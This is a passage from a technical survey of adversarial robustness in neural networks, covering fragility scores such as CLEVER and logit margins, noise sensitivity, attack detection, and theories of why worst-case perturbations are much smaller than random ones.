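A strong attack can take thousands of passes through a network for each input, which is too slow for a system that has to answer in real time. A faster score could warn that an output is unreliable, but the right score depends on whether the operator wants to know which clean inputs are fragile, which kinds of noise will disturb a particular input, or whether an attacker has already altered an input. For example, a forecast can be fragile to a perturbation that no real sensor would produce, and an altered image can lie so far inside the wrong class that a small further change has no effect. A fragile output can still be correct, as when a correctly labelled image lies close to a boundary.

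### Scores for fragile inputs

For regression, the natural score is the largest first-order instability ratio, σ₁‖x‖/‖f(x)‖. Power iteration gives σ₁, and the rest takes one forward pass.

For a classifier, σ₁ measures only how fast the logits can change, and the logit margin measures only how much change the label can withstand. The linearised boundary distance accounts for both by dividing the margin by the length of its gradient, but it requires a backward pass for each rival class. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, call this ratio linearised robustness.

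Suppose a two-class network gives one image a margin of 8 with a gradient of length 80, and another image a margin of 1 with a gradient of length 2. Dividing each margin by its gradient length gives linearised distances of 0.1 and 0.5, so the first image is more fragile, even though ranking by logit margin alone would make it the more stable of the two.

The norm of the loss gradient is another quick score. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) argues from the first-order estimate that images with larger loss gradients are more vulnerable. But a confident network has a small loss gradient even where its logits are very sensitive. The cross-entropy gradients for the two images above have norms of 0.027 and 0.54, so this score also ranks them in the wrong order.

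Finlay and colleagues also estimate the distance to misclassification as

(ℓ₀ − ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ‖,

where ℓ is the loss at the image and ℓ₀ is the smallest loss at which the network misclassifies it. With two classes, ℓ₀ is log 2, or 0.69, and the estimates for the two images are about 26 and 0.7. The estimate for the first image is 260 times too large, because the cross-entropy loss barely rises until most of the margin has gone. Logits do not flatten out in this way, which makes them a better basis for a linear estimate. With ten classes there is a further uncertainty, since ℓ₀ can be anywhere from log 2 to log 10, or 2.30.

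The evidence that gradient norms predict instability comes mostly from comparing networks, not images. Finlay and colleagues report that a network's median adversarial distance is inversely proportional to its average gradient norm. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an average loss-gradient norm of 1.90 and a median distance of 0.09, and a moderately regularised one had 0.59 and 0.30, which is consistent with that relation. But their most strongly regularised network had a norm of 1.02 and a median distance of 0.52, about three times the predicted distance.

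### CLEVER

The linearised distance relies on the gradient at a single point. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead estimate the largest gradient anywhere in a ball of radius R around the input. Let m be the gap between the predicted class's logit and a rival's, and let L be the largest dual norm that the gradient of this gap reaches in the ball. No perturbation smaller than

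min(m/L, R)

can close the gap. The cap at R is there because L does not limit the gradient outside the ball. Their score, CLEVER, replaces L with a statistical estimate:

1. Choose 1,024 random points in the ball, compute the gradient norm at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a probability distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point, a, as the estimate of L.
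4. Report min(m/a, R).
5. To cover every possible wrong label, repeat the calculation for each rival class and take the smallest result.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. The largest of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distribution. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end point, which suits gradient norms because they are bounded. Its probability of a value below y is

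exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a,

where b and c control its width and shape. The fit extrapolates from the maxima in the sample to a limit that no sample may have reached.

The toy network shows the effect of the larger search region. The table uses the true maximum gradient within a radius of 2 instead of the statistical estimate.

| Input | Logit margin | Linearised distance | CLEVER | True distance |
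|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 7 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| (3, 3.1) | 36.1 | 25.5 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| (3, 4) | 37 | 26.2 | 0.87 | 1.58 |

At the last two inputs, the second ReLU is off, so the linearised distance misses the steep slope on the other side of the line x₁ = x₂. CLEVER includes this slope and stays below the true distance.

In a large network, random samples may miss the steepest places. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so when Weng and colleagues sampled uniformly with R = 5, half of the points for a CIFAR-10 image were more than 4.998 away from it. Their average CIFAR-10 scores were all below 1, so the scores depend on gradients measured at very noisy images, far outside the region they describe.

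For nearly all images, a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution. This gives only limited support for the distribution, because the test used the same samples as the fit and cannot detect a small, steep region that every sample missed.

The score is supposed to be a lower bound, so it is wrong if an attack succeeds with a smaller perturbation. Weng and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. With random target labels and ℓ2 distances, the score was too high for 2% of images on MobileNet, 2% on ResNet-50 and 23% on Inception-v3. With the least likely label as the target, it was too high for 25% on Inception-v3. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the score for the runner-up class averaged 0.60, but the attack succeeded with an average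 perturbation of 0.26.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its result is not guaranteed to be one. His example is a network that first rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. Rounding hardly changes the network's predictions, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER would treat a highly sensitive network as constant. The theory behind CLEVER does not cover rounding, which makes the function discontinuous, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. The theory then applies, but the ramps can be so narrow that the points CLEVER samples almost never land on one. Numerical rounding inside an ordinary network can have the same effect, and the method includes no check for it.

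Weng, Zhang and colleagues reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intend the score for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can run the rounding step as usual but treat it as the identity when computing gradients. They tested this on DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. Reducing each colour channel to 3 bits lowered the average score for the runner-up class from 0.142 to 0.102, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115, so neither step made the network look falsely robust. This method handles rounding that the user knows about but does not help with numerical failures they have not noticed, and the score remains an estimate.

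The reply also adds a second-order version for networks with smooth activation functions. If the gap has a gradient of length s at the input, and κ is the largest curvature in the ball, a perturbation of size ε closes the gap by at most sε + ½κε². Setting this equal to m gives the distance

(−s + √(s² + 2κm)) / κ.

For m = 2, s = 5 and κ = 10, this distance is 0.31, while the linearised distance is 0.4. Estimating κ again requires random sampling. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average second-order score was slightly higher than the original for the runner-up class (0.026 against 0.024) but lower for random targets (0.036 against 0.049). Carlini and Wagner's attack needed perturbations of 0.101 for the runner-up class and 0.264 for random targets, so both scores were conservative on this network.

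CLEVER also computes far more gradients than an attack on the same image would. With the original settings, it computes 512,000 per rival class, or about 4.6 million for one CIFAR-10 image.

### When the logit margin is enough

The logit margin needs only the forward pass that produces the prediction. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, worked out when it can replace the distance to the decision boundary. They call a network margin-consistent if both quantities put every pair of inputs in the same order:

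d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂),

where d is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a margin threshold to separate fragile inputs from robust ones at every budget. If the condition holds, the threshold can be the margin of the fragile input with the largest d, because every other fragile input has a margin no larger than that and every robust input has a larger one. If the condition fails, some pair of inputs has its distances and margins in opposite orders. The two images above are such a pair, with distances of 0.1 and 0.5 but margins of 8 and 1. At a budget of 0.3, only the first is fragile, but any threshold that flags it also flags the second.

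Real networks satisfy the condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely they do. Kendall's τ is the share of input pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties, a τ of 0.75 means the scores agree on 87.5% of pairs. They tested 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All of these networks were trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They used the FAB attack to estimate the distance to the boundary for all 10,000 test images. They also tested ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, and five ImageNet networks on 1,000 images.

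The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that the score ranks a random fragile input as more fragile than a random robust one. The last column gives the share of robust inputs that the score wrongly flags as fragile when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the fragile ones.

| Networks | Budget | τ | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 of the 19 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.68–0.82 | 93–98% | 13–33% |
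| CIFAR-10, the other two | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.28 and 0.43 | 67% and 83% | 83% and 83% |
| CIFAR-100, all 13 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.74–0.85 | 94–98% | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, ten networks | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.66–0.80 | 96–99% | 6–22% |
| ImageNet, five networks | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.63–0.78 | 91–96% | 25–36% |

For most of these networks, the logit margin ranks images by fragility well for a score that takes almost no extra computation. It is less useful for detecting fragile images, because catching nearly all of them often means also flagging a fifth or more of the robust ones. Ngnawé and colleagues found that it gives nearly the same results as the exact distance to the boundary in the network's last hidden layer. They did not compare it with σ₁, gradient norms or CLEVER, so it is an open question whether a slower score would rank the images better.

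The study covers only robustly trained networks because an ordinary network has almost no robust images at these budgets to separate from the non-robust ones. The margin may also work better after robust training. If the gradient of the margin had the same length everywhere, the linearised distance would be proportional to the margin. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks the Jacobian's singular values and keeps the network closer to linear, so it may also make the gradient lengths more alike. Ngnawé and colleagues similarly suggest that margin consistency should hold if the layers before the last one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that cross the boundary.

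Robust training does not guarantee that the margin reflects an image's distance to the boundary. The network with a τ of 0.43 had an adversarial accuracy of 63.9%, one of the highest in the study. Both exceptions came from training methods designed to increase each image's distance to the boundary directly, which might disturb the relation between distance and margin. For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the distance from the last hidden layer, using 5,000 training images with measured distances. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62 and reduced the false alarms to 51% and 33%, so the hidden layer contained some information about distance that the margin did not reflect.

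The adversarial accuracy of a margin-consistent network is also quicker to estimate. One can attack a few hundred images, find the margin that best separates the fragile ones from the rest, and count how many of the remaining images are correctly classified with a larger margin. For most of the CIFAR-10 networks, attacking 300 images was enough to estimate the adversarial accuracy to within 2 percentage points on average.

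*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to 143 microscope slides of lung tumours. It uses small margins to identify unreliable diagnoses and gives those slides more weight in training. The paper reports a τ of 0.88 on training data and 0.64 on validation data, but it describes these as the agreement between the network's features and its logits. This does not establish that small margins identify fragile slides, because it does not compare the margin with the distance that an attack finds. The drop from training to validation data is a reason to measure τ on data that the network has not seen.

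### Which noise will disturb an input

A fragility score concerns the worst perturbation, but an engineer may know what kind of noise an instrument produces. Let δ be random noise with an average of zero and covariance matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of δᵢδⱼ. For small noise the output changes by about Jδ, and

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ = tr(JδδᵀJᵀ),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Averaging over the noise replaces δδᵀ with C, so the expected squared output change is

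tr(JCJᵀ).

In terms of the Jacobian's singular values and vectors, this equals

σ₁²(v₁ᵀCv₁) + σ₂²(v₂ᵀCv₂) + ⋯.

Each bracket is the variance of the noise along one singular vector. Noise therefore does more harm when more of its variance lies along directions that the network amplifies. White noise has the same variance s² in every direction, so the expression becomes s²(σ₁² + σ₂² + ⋯). Liu and colleagues use this case to motivate a training penalty on the sum of squared singular values.

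Consider a network with 10,000 inputs, one singular value of 100 and 9,999 singular values of 1. White noise with a root-mean-square length of 1 has a variance of 1/10,000 in each direction. The expected squared output change is

(100² + 9,999 × 1²) / 10,000 ≈ 2,

so the network amplifies white noise by √2 ≈ 1.4. It amplifies noise along the top direction by 100. For noise in between, the amplification depends on the share of its squared length that lies along the top direction.

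| Share along the top direction | Amplification |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (white noise) | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 32 |
| 100% | 100 |

Noise with only 1% of its squared length in the top direction does seven times as much damage as white noise of the same size. This may be why slow drifts disturbed the tsunami network but white noise did not. A test with white noise would not detect this effect.

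Correlation between sensors can raise or lower the effect. Take the earlier example J = [3, 4; 0, 5] and noise with a root-mean-square length of 0.1, split equally between the two inputs. If r is the correlation between their errors, the expected squared output change is

0.005 × (50 + 24r).

If each sensor's accuracy stays the same, independent errors change the output by 0.50 (root mean square). The change is 0.60 when the errors have a correlation of 0.9, and 0.38 when the correlation is −0.9.

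If the noise also has a constant offset b, such as a calibration error, the expected squared change increases by ‖Jb‖². An offset can change the output more than the random part does if it lies along a sensitive direction.

For a large network, one can estimate the trace by averaging ‖Jδ‖² over noise samples δ, or drop the linear approximation and run the network on noisy inputs. If the noise covariance C is factored as AAᵀ, the most harmful pattern that the instrument is likely to produce is Au, where u is the top right singular vector of JA. Power iteration can compute u. The pattern may differ from the Jacobian's top direction if the instrument rarely produces noise in that direction.

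The formula depends on the noise only through its covariance, so Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise with the same variance have the same expected effect, as long as the noise is small and independent from pixel to pixel. This agrees with *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020). When Dziedzic and Krishnan added noise to adversarial images to recover the correct label, the size of the noise mattered much more than its distribution. The formula does not explain why they found the same for several kinds of image compression.

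### Detecting an attack that has already happened

Many attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works, so they stop just past the decision boundary. An input near a boundary usually has a small logit margin and a label that changes easily, and detectors can test for both.

Finlay and colleagues computed the Jacobian of a CIFAR-10 network's outputs with respect to the image. They rejected the image if any row of the Jacobian, which is the gradient of one output, had a length above 2.45. They chose this threshold to reject about 5% of clean images. They tested the rule against PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the Boundary attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels.

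| Images | Rejected | Median ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6% | none |
| PGD | 96% | 0.31 |
| Boundary attack | 100% | 0.36 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.34 |
| Carlini and Wagner, built to evade detection | 22% | 0.81 |

For the last row, Finlay and colleagues added a penalty on the loss gradient to the attack, so that it searched for adversarial images with small gradients. The detector then missed 78% of them. Evasion required larger perturbations, with a median 2.4 times that of the ordinary attack, but spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, the median perturbation is still less than 4 levels per value on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack that penalised the exact quantity the detector measures, instead of the loss gradient, might have evaded it more often.

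A 6% false-alarm rate is a problem if attacks are rare, even when attackers do not try to evade the detector. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector catches 96% of adversarial images, fewer than 2% of the images it rejects will be adversarial.

Other signs have the same weakness. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the largest curvature of the network's output was on average about ten times higher at adversarial images than at clean ones. Adding a little noise or compression often restored the correct label, raising accuracy on attacked images from zero to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. A label that changes under slight noise is therefore a warning sign. But an attacker can push the image far enough past the decision boundary that slight noise no longer restores the correct label. One form of compression kept accuracy as high as 50% against attackers who did not know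 about it, but accuracy fell to zero when the attack accounted for the compression.

The logit margin also detects attacks that stop at the decision boundary. In one CIFAR-10 network that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, 99% of the adversarial images had margins of 0.06 or less, far below the threshold of 11.04 for flagging fragile images. These were the closest adversarial images that FAB could find, so small margins were to be expected. Ngnawé and colleagues leave inputs designed to have large margins to future work.

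### Testing a predictor

Before relying on a fragility score, one should test it on the network and the kind of input for which it will be used:

1. Fix the norm, the budget and the definition of failure. For regression, failure could be an output change above a stated percentage.
2. Run a strong attack on several hundred inputs or more, and label each one fragile if the attack succeeds. Set aside inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, because a fragility score does not predict errors.
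3. Check the labels with a different attack. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the adversarial accuracy implied by FAB with AutoAttack's figure, and the average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.
4. Compute the score for every input and measure the ranking with AUROC, or with Kendall's τ if the attack also gives distances.
5. Choose a threshold on half of the inputs. On the other half, measure the share of fragile inputs that it catches and the share of robust inputs that it flags.
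6. Do the same for the logit margin, or for σ₁‖x‖/‖f(x)‖ in regression, to see whether a more elaborate score is worth the computing time.

The second attack should include a search that does not use gradients, because gradient masking can make both PGD and a gradient-based score wrongly indicate that an input is stable.

A margin threshold does not transfer from one network to another. In the study by Ngnawé and colleagues, the threshold that detected 95% of fragile CIFAR-10 images ranged from 1.20 to 11.04 across networks.

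The budget also determines whether the test is informative. At a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.01, only 31 of the images that Johnson and Rim's MNIST classifier got right were fragile. A detector that flagged no images would be right 99.7% of the time, and an AUROC would depend on how the score happened to rank those 31. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, all the correctly classified images were fragile, so a detector that flagged every image would always be right, and the AUROC is undefined because there are no robust images to compare with. The relative budget of 0.1, at which AutoAttack fooled the classifier on 28% of images, would give a much better test. Ngnawé and colleagues similarly warn that the fragile and robust groups become too unequal in size at ℓ∞ budgets below 2/255 or above 16/255.

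Ranking inputs by their measured distance to the boundary avoids the need for two groups, but it does not make the test useful on a very fragile network. If all the distances are far below the budget, their order has little practical meaning, and small errors in the attack's estimates can change it.

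## Why worst-case changes are so much larger than random ones

A network can pass a test with random noise and still fail under a much smaller adversarial perturbation. Part of this difference comes from geometry and affects any function with many inputs. The rest depends on which input features the network has learned to use, and researchers disagree about how to explain it.

### The measured gap

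In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured the gap on image classifiers. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a small convolutional network on each. For every correctly classified image, they looked for the shortest step along the loss gradient that changed the label. If they found one, they added 2,000 random perturbations to the image, at several multiples of that step's length. They ran similar tests on Fashion MNIST clothing pictures, German traffic signs and two ready-made ImageNet classifiers.

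| Test images | Attack succeeds | Noise 2× as long | Noise 5× as long | Noise 10× as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53% | 0.1% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs | 77% | 0.4% | 5% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94% | not reported | not reported | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97% | not reported | not reported | 1.4% |

The noise columns give the share of attackable images whose label changed under at least one of the 2,000 perturbations. The first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes.

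Their 2023 preprint reports that, on CIFAR-10, random perturbations ten times as large as the adversarial ones mostly fail. This is true of single perturbations. Even on two images where random noise could fool the network, only 4.15% and 0.2% of perturbations of that size changed the label. But when 2,000 were tried on each attackable image, at least one fooled the network on 41% of those images.

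### Why noise misses the boundary

Suppose that the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance r. Noise changes the label only if it moves the image at least r towards the boundary. With n inputs, random noise of length R typically moves the image only R/√n along any one direction. Sutton and colleagues prove that a perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R crosses the boundary with probability at most

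½(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so at R = 10r the bound is about one in ten million.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already shown that the random noise a linear classifier can withstand is larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √n. The exact factor depends on how often the noise is allowed to change the label. If the limit is 1% of the time, the factor is about √n/2.33, or 24 for CIFAR-10.

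A flat boundary explains why the gap exists but predicts too large a gap. At a success rate of one in ten million, 2,000 attempts would succeed on at most 0.02% of images, far below the 41% in the experiment. One possible reason is that the attack searched along a single gradient and may have missed a closer boundary. For the two images above, a flat boundary at about a third and a half of the measured distance would account for the success rates of 4.15% and 0.2%, respectively. For noise to succeed about once in 2,000 attempts on ImageNet, the boundary would have to be at about a twelfth of the measured distance. The other possibility is that the boundary curves towards the image in many directions. Repeating the experiment with a stronger attack, such as PGD, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

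### What a margin hides

Sutton and colleagues also explain how a classifier can be accurate and resistant to noise yet easy to attack. In their simplest model, each class fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the centres are 2r apart, and a flat boundary lies halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily if r is small. But in high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume is close to any given plane through its centre, so almost every point is about r from the boundary and on the correct side.

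With uniform distributions, n = 3,072 and r = 0.1, the theorems give an error rate below one in a million. A perturbation of length 0.2 can change the label of almost every point, while random noise of length up to 1 changes it at most 2% of the time. The classifier is linear with a slope of 1, so this vulnerability does not require a large Jacobian.

The effect depends on the margin r. If each class instead fills half a ball and the flat faces touch, typical points are about 1/√n from the boundary, and noise of length 1 moves them about that far towards or away from it. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of a label change then stays above a fixed positive value, however large n is. For noise of length 1, it tends to 25% as n grows. A small gap between the data and the boundary is therefore enough to make a noise test miss the vulnerability.

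### The linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes networks' vulnerability to behaving too much like linear functions. In a linear function of many inputs, tiny changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the output.

For example, let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ⋯ have 10,000 inputs of typical size 1 and independent random weights of typical size 0.01. The input vector then has length 100 and the weight vector has length 1. The 10,000 terms have random signs and largely cancel, so the output is typically about 1 in size.

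Suppose the output is 0.8. A step of length 1 directly against w is only 1% of the input's length, but it lowers the output to −0.2, changing its sign. A random step of the same length changes the output by only about 0.01. A step of length 1 against or along w can change the sign for about 68% of inputs, and a step of length 2 can do so for about 95%.

The ℓ∞ case is similar. If the weights are normally distributed, changing every input by 0.01 in the worst direction changes the output by about 0.8. Each input contributes only about 0.00008, but all the contributions have the same sign.

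For a linear function without a constant term, the distance to the boundary divided by the input's length is

|w·x| / (‖w‖‖x‖),

which is the absolute cosine of the angle between w and x. Making all the weights larger does not change this ratio. The function is fragile because its weight vector is almost perpendicular to the input, as two random vectors in 10,000 dimensions usually are.

Trained networks are somewhat more robust than this random model. For the aeroplane-and-cat network, successful attacks on test images have an average length of 1.21. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30, so the average attack is about 4% of the image's length, compared with 1/√3072 = 1.8% for random weights. The 4% may be too high because it comes from a simple attack.

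A large number of inputs does not by itself make a classifier fragile. Suppose each pixel in every image becomes a 2 × 2 block, and the network first averages each block. The image and the smallest adversarial perturbation both become twice as long, so the ratio between them stays the same. But random noise of a given length has a quarter of its former effect, because spreading it over four times as many inputs halves the noise in each one, and averaging each block halves it again. The gap between random and worst-case changes therefore doubles, although the network is no more vulnerable than before.

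### One gradient step in a random network

A ReLU network is not linear, so the calculation above needs a further argument before it applies to one. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, provide this argument for networks with random weights. Their two-layer network is

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + ⋯ + a_hσ(w_h·x),

where σ is the activation function. The entries of each wᵢ are independent normal numbers with variance 1/n, and each aᵢ is normal with variance 1/h. The input x is fixed and has length √n. The theorem says that as n and h grow, one step along or against the gradient changes the sign of f with probability tending to 1, while the length of the step relative to x tends to zero.

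For ReLU, the typical size of the output and the length of the gradient are both close to √½ ≈ 0.71. If the function is nearly linear along the step, a step of length 2 therefore changes the output's sign about 95% of the time. With 10,000 inputs, this step is 2% of the input's length, as in the linear model. For the probability to approach 1, the step must grow with n, though only slowly, because the output is occasionally much larger than usual.

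The proof is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network. Montanari and Wu handle this by noting that the slopes of the hidden units depend on the first-layer weights only through the h numbers wᵢ·x. Once these are fixed, the part of each weight vector perpendicular to x is still random, and this part determines most of the gradient. The gradient is almost perpendicular to x, with only about 1/√n of its length along x. A similar argument shows that the function is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for the attack to work.

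Earlier theorems applied only to networks of limited width. According to Montanari and Wu, Daniely and Schacham covered ReLU networks in which each layer is narrow compared with the one before. Bubeck and colleagues covered two-layer networks, with width growing more slowly than exponentially in n for smooth activations and at most about exp(n^0.24) for ReLU. Bartlett and colleagues extended the ReLU result to more layers, with widths up to exp(nᶜ) for some small c. These results left open whether extremely wide networks are safer. Montanari and Wu remove the width limits for networks with two or more layers and a broad class of activation functions.

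The theorem still requires inputs with a suitable norm. For example, if σ(t) = max(0, t − 1) and the input has a very small norm, every unit outputs zero and small perturbations don't change the output.

These theorems apply to networks at the start of training. Training makes the weights depend on the training images, so the gradient need not stay nearly perpendicular to those images. Montanari and Wu mention one result for trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it covers only training sets no larger than about √n. That would be about 55 images for CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000. The theorems show that fragility can exist without training, but they leave open why training doesn't remove it.

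### Classifiers that are not flexible enough

Fawzi and colleagues argue that the cause is low flexibility, meaning the classifier is too simple for the task. They illustrate this with square images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. They add a small amount *a* to every pixel in the images with a vertical line and subtract it from every pixel in the others, so the vertical-line images are slightly brighter.

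A linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the pixels, but it cannot detect the direction of the line. The average distance from the images to its boundary is a√n, the largest for any linear classifier that labels every image correctly. For a 28 × 28 image with a = 0.001, the distance is 0.028, about 0.5% of the image's norm. In a 2 × 2 version of the problem, a quadratic classifier could detect the line's direction, and the smallest change that fooled this classifier altered that direction visibly.

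Two proven limits hold for any training method. If a linear classifier has a low error rate, the average distance from inputs to its boundary cannot be large when the class averages are close together. For quadratic classifiers, the corresponding limit depends on the difference between the classes' second moments (the averages of products of pairs of pixels). In many datasets, this difference is much larger than the difference between the class averages.

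Deep networks can fit very complicated data but are still fragile, so a lack of flexibility cannot fully explain their fragility. The line example suggests that ordinary training also contributes, because it does not favour more stable features. A deep network could learn the direction of the line, but it could also reach perfect accuracy from brightness alone.

### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, argue that the gap between random and worst-case perturbations cannot explain why networks are fragile, because the best possible classifiers have a similar gap. Their first example has n training points, each a random vector of length about √n with its own class. The points are about √(2n) apart, so a classifier that chooses the nearest training point withstands any perturbation shorter than about √(2n)/2.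 For n = 10,000, this limit is about 71, compared with a typical input length of 100.

Gao and colleagues compare this classifier with a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class at each training point. The weight vector for one class must then be perpendicular to the other n − 1 training points, which leaves only one direction. The class's own training point has a component of only about 1 along that direction. The network does not use the rest of the point, which they call feature compression. They prove that, with high probability, a perturbation of constant size changes the label, however large n is.

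| Classifier | Random noise withstood | Worst perturbation withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest training point | Order n | Order √n |
| Linear network | Order √n | Constant |

The ratio between the two columns is of order √n for both classifiers, although the network is far more fragile. This is a good reason not to use the ratio as a measure of fragility. The result is consistent with the geometric explanation of why noise tests miss the problem, because that explanation does not determine how close the boundary should be.

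The example is weaker evidence about what causes the fragility. Choosing the nearest training point xᵢ is the same as choosing the class with the largest score

x·xᵢ − ‖xᵢ‖²/2,

which a one-layer linear network with biases can compute. A linear network can therefore be as stable as the best classifier here, and the fragility comes from requiring scores of exactly 1 and 0. Gao and colleagues defend this condition by reporting that networks trained in practice behaved as the theory predicts.

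Their second example has 2ⁿ points, each the product of a random matrix and a list of n entries of 1 or −1. The label is the last entry. A linear network that outputs the label exactly must ignore the other n − 1 entries, even though points in opposite classes are at least a constant times √n apart. A more flexible classifier could use those distances, so this is also a case of low flexibility. For nonlinear networks, they assume that the network is nearly linear around a point and get the √n factor by treating the gradients as random vectors. They do not derive either property from training.

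Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features" in the data, meaning patterns that predict the label but change under a tiny perturbation. Drawing on feature compression, Gao and colleagues suggest instead that such a pattern may be one small part of a robust feature, so deleting it from the data could remove something a stable classifier needs. They also cite work in which networks trained on supposedly robust features remained fragile under stronger attacks.

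### Compressible weights

The structure of the weights can make a network more fragile. A weight matrix is spectrally compressible when a few of its singular values are much larger than the rest, so a low-rank matrix can replace it with little loss. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue that this compressibility creates a few very sensitive directions. They make a similar argument for matrices in which a few rows, and therefore a few hidden units, dominate.

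Worst-case changes are much larger than random ones when a matrix's Frobenius norm is concentrated in a few singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. A matrix with 100 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 10. If a matrix has the same norm but only four nonzero singular values, all equal, each is 5, so it amplifies the worst perturbation five times as much. Both matrices amplify white noise equally on average.

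Their theorem bounds the largest singular value of an h × h matrix W. In the simplest case, with k equal singular values and the rest zero, the bound is

(√h / k) · ‖W‖_F,

where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. For h = 100 and k = 4 this gives 25, although the true value is 5 and no singular value can exceed the Frobenius norm of 10. The bound is therefore uninformative when k is below √h. A growing upper bound does not prove that a network is becoming more fragile, so the experiments are the more important evidence.

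Barsbey and colleagues trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 units. They added a penalty that concentrated the singular values, and held the Frobenius norm fixed so that the overall size of the weights could not affect the result. As the weights became more compressible, adversarial accuracy fell sharply. The adversarial perturbations aligned more closely with the top singular vectors and caused larger relative changes in the hidden layer. Barsbey and colleagues found the same loss of robustness in convolutional networks and transformers, and after adversarial training.

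Another experiment compared compressible weights with large weights. Making a few rows dominate while holding the Frobenius norm fixed increased vulnerability to both ordinary attacks and universal perturbations. Increasing the norm without making the weights more compressible increased vulnerability only to ordinary attacks. Universal perturbations may therefore be a sign of compressible weights, but they can have other causes. In the two-ball model of Sutton and colleagues, for example, the boundary is a single flat surface, so a perturbation that pushes one point well past it usually works on the rest of the class too.

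Compressibility probably worsens existing fragility instead of creating all of it. Barsbey and colleagues tested their ordinarily trained networks at a quarter of the usual attack budgets so that differences would be visible, which suggests that even the less compressible networks failed at full budgets.

### Directions that a layer suppresses

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, July 2026) examined three models that answer questions about images: Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. It reports that attacks tend to move a model's internal representation of the image towards the bottom singular vectors of the next weight matrix, which are the input directions that the matrix shrinks the most. This happens even when the attack is not designed to do this. The matrix then suppresses much of the information about the image.

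Attacks designed to encourage this shift damaged the models' answers more than existing attacks did. The improvement was largest for Qwen2.5-VL, which has the highest proportion of nearly suppressed directions, and smallest for Gemma-3, which has the lowest, but three models are too few to establish a trend. An analogy with inverse problems, where small measurement errors can ruin the reconstruction of a signal, motivated these attacks. The analogy is not a theorem about these networks, which do not invert their weight matrices.

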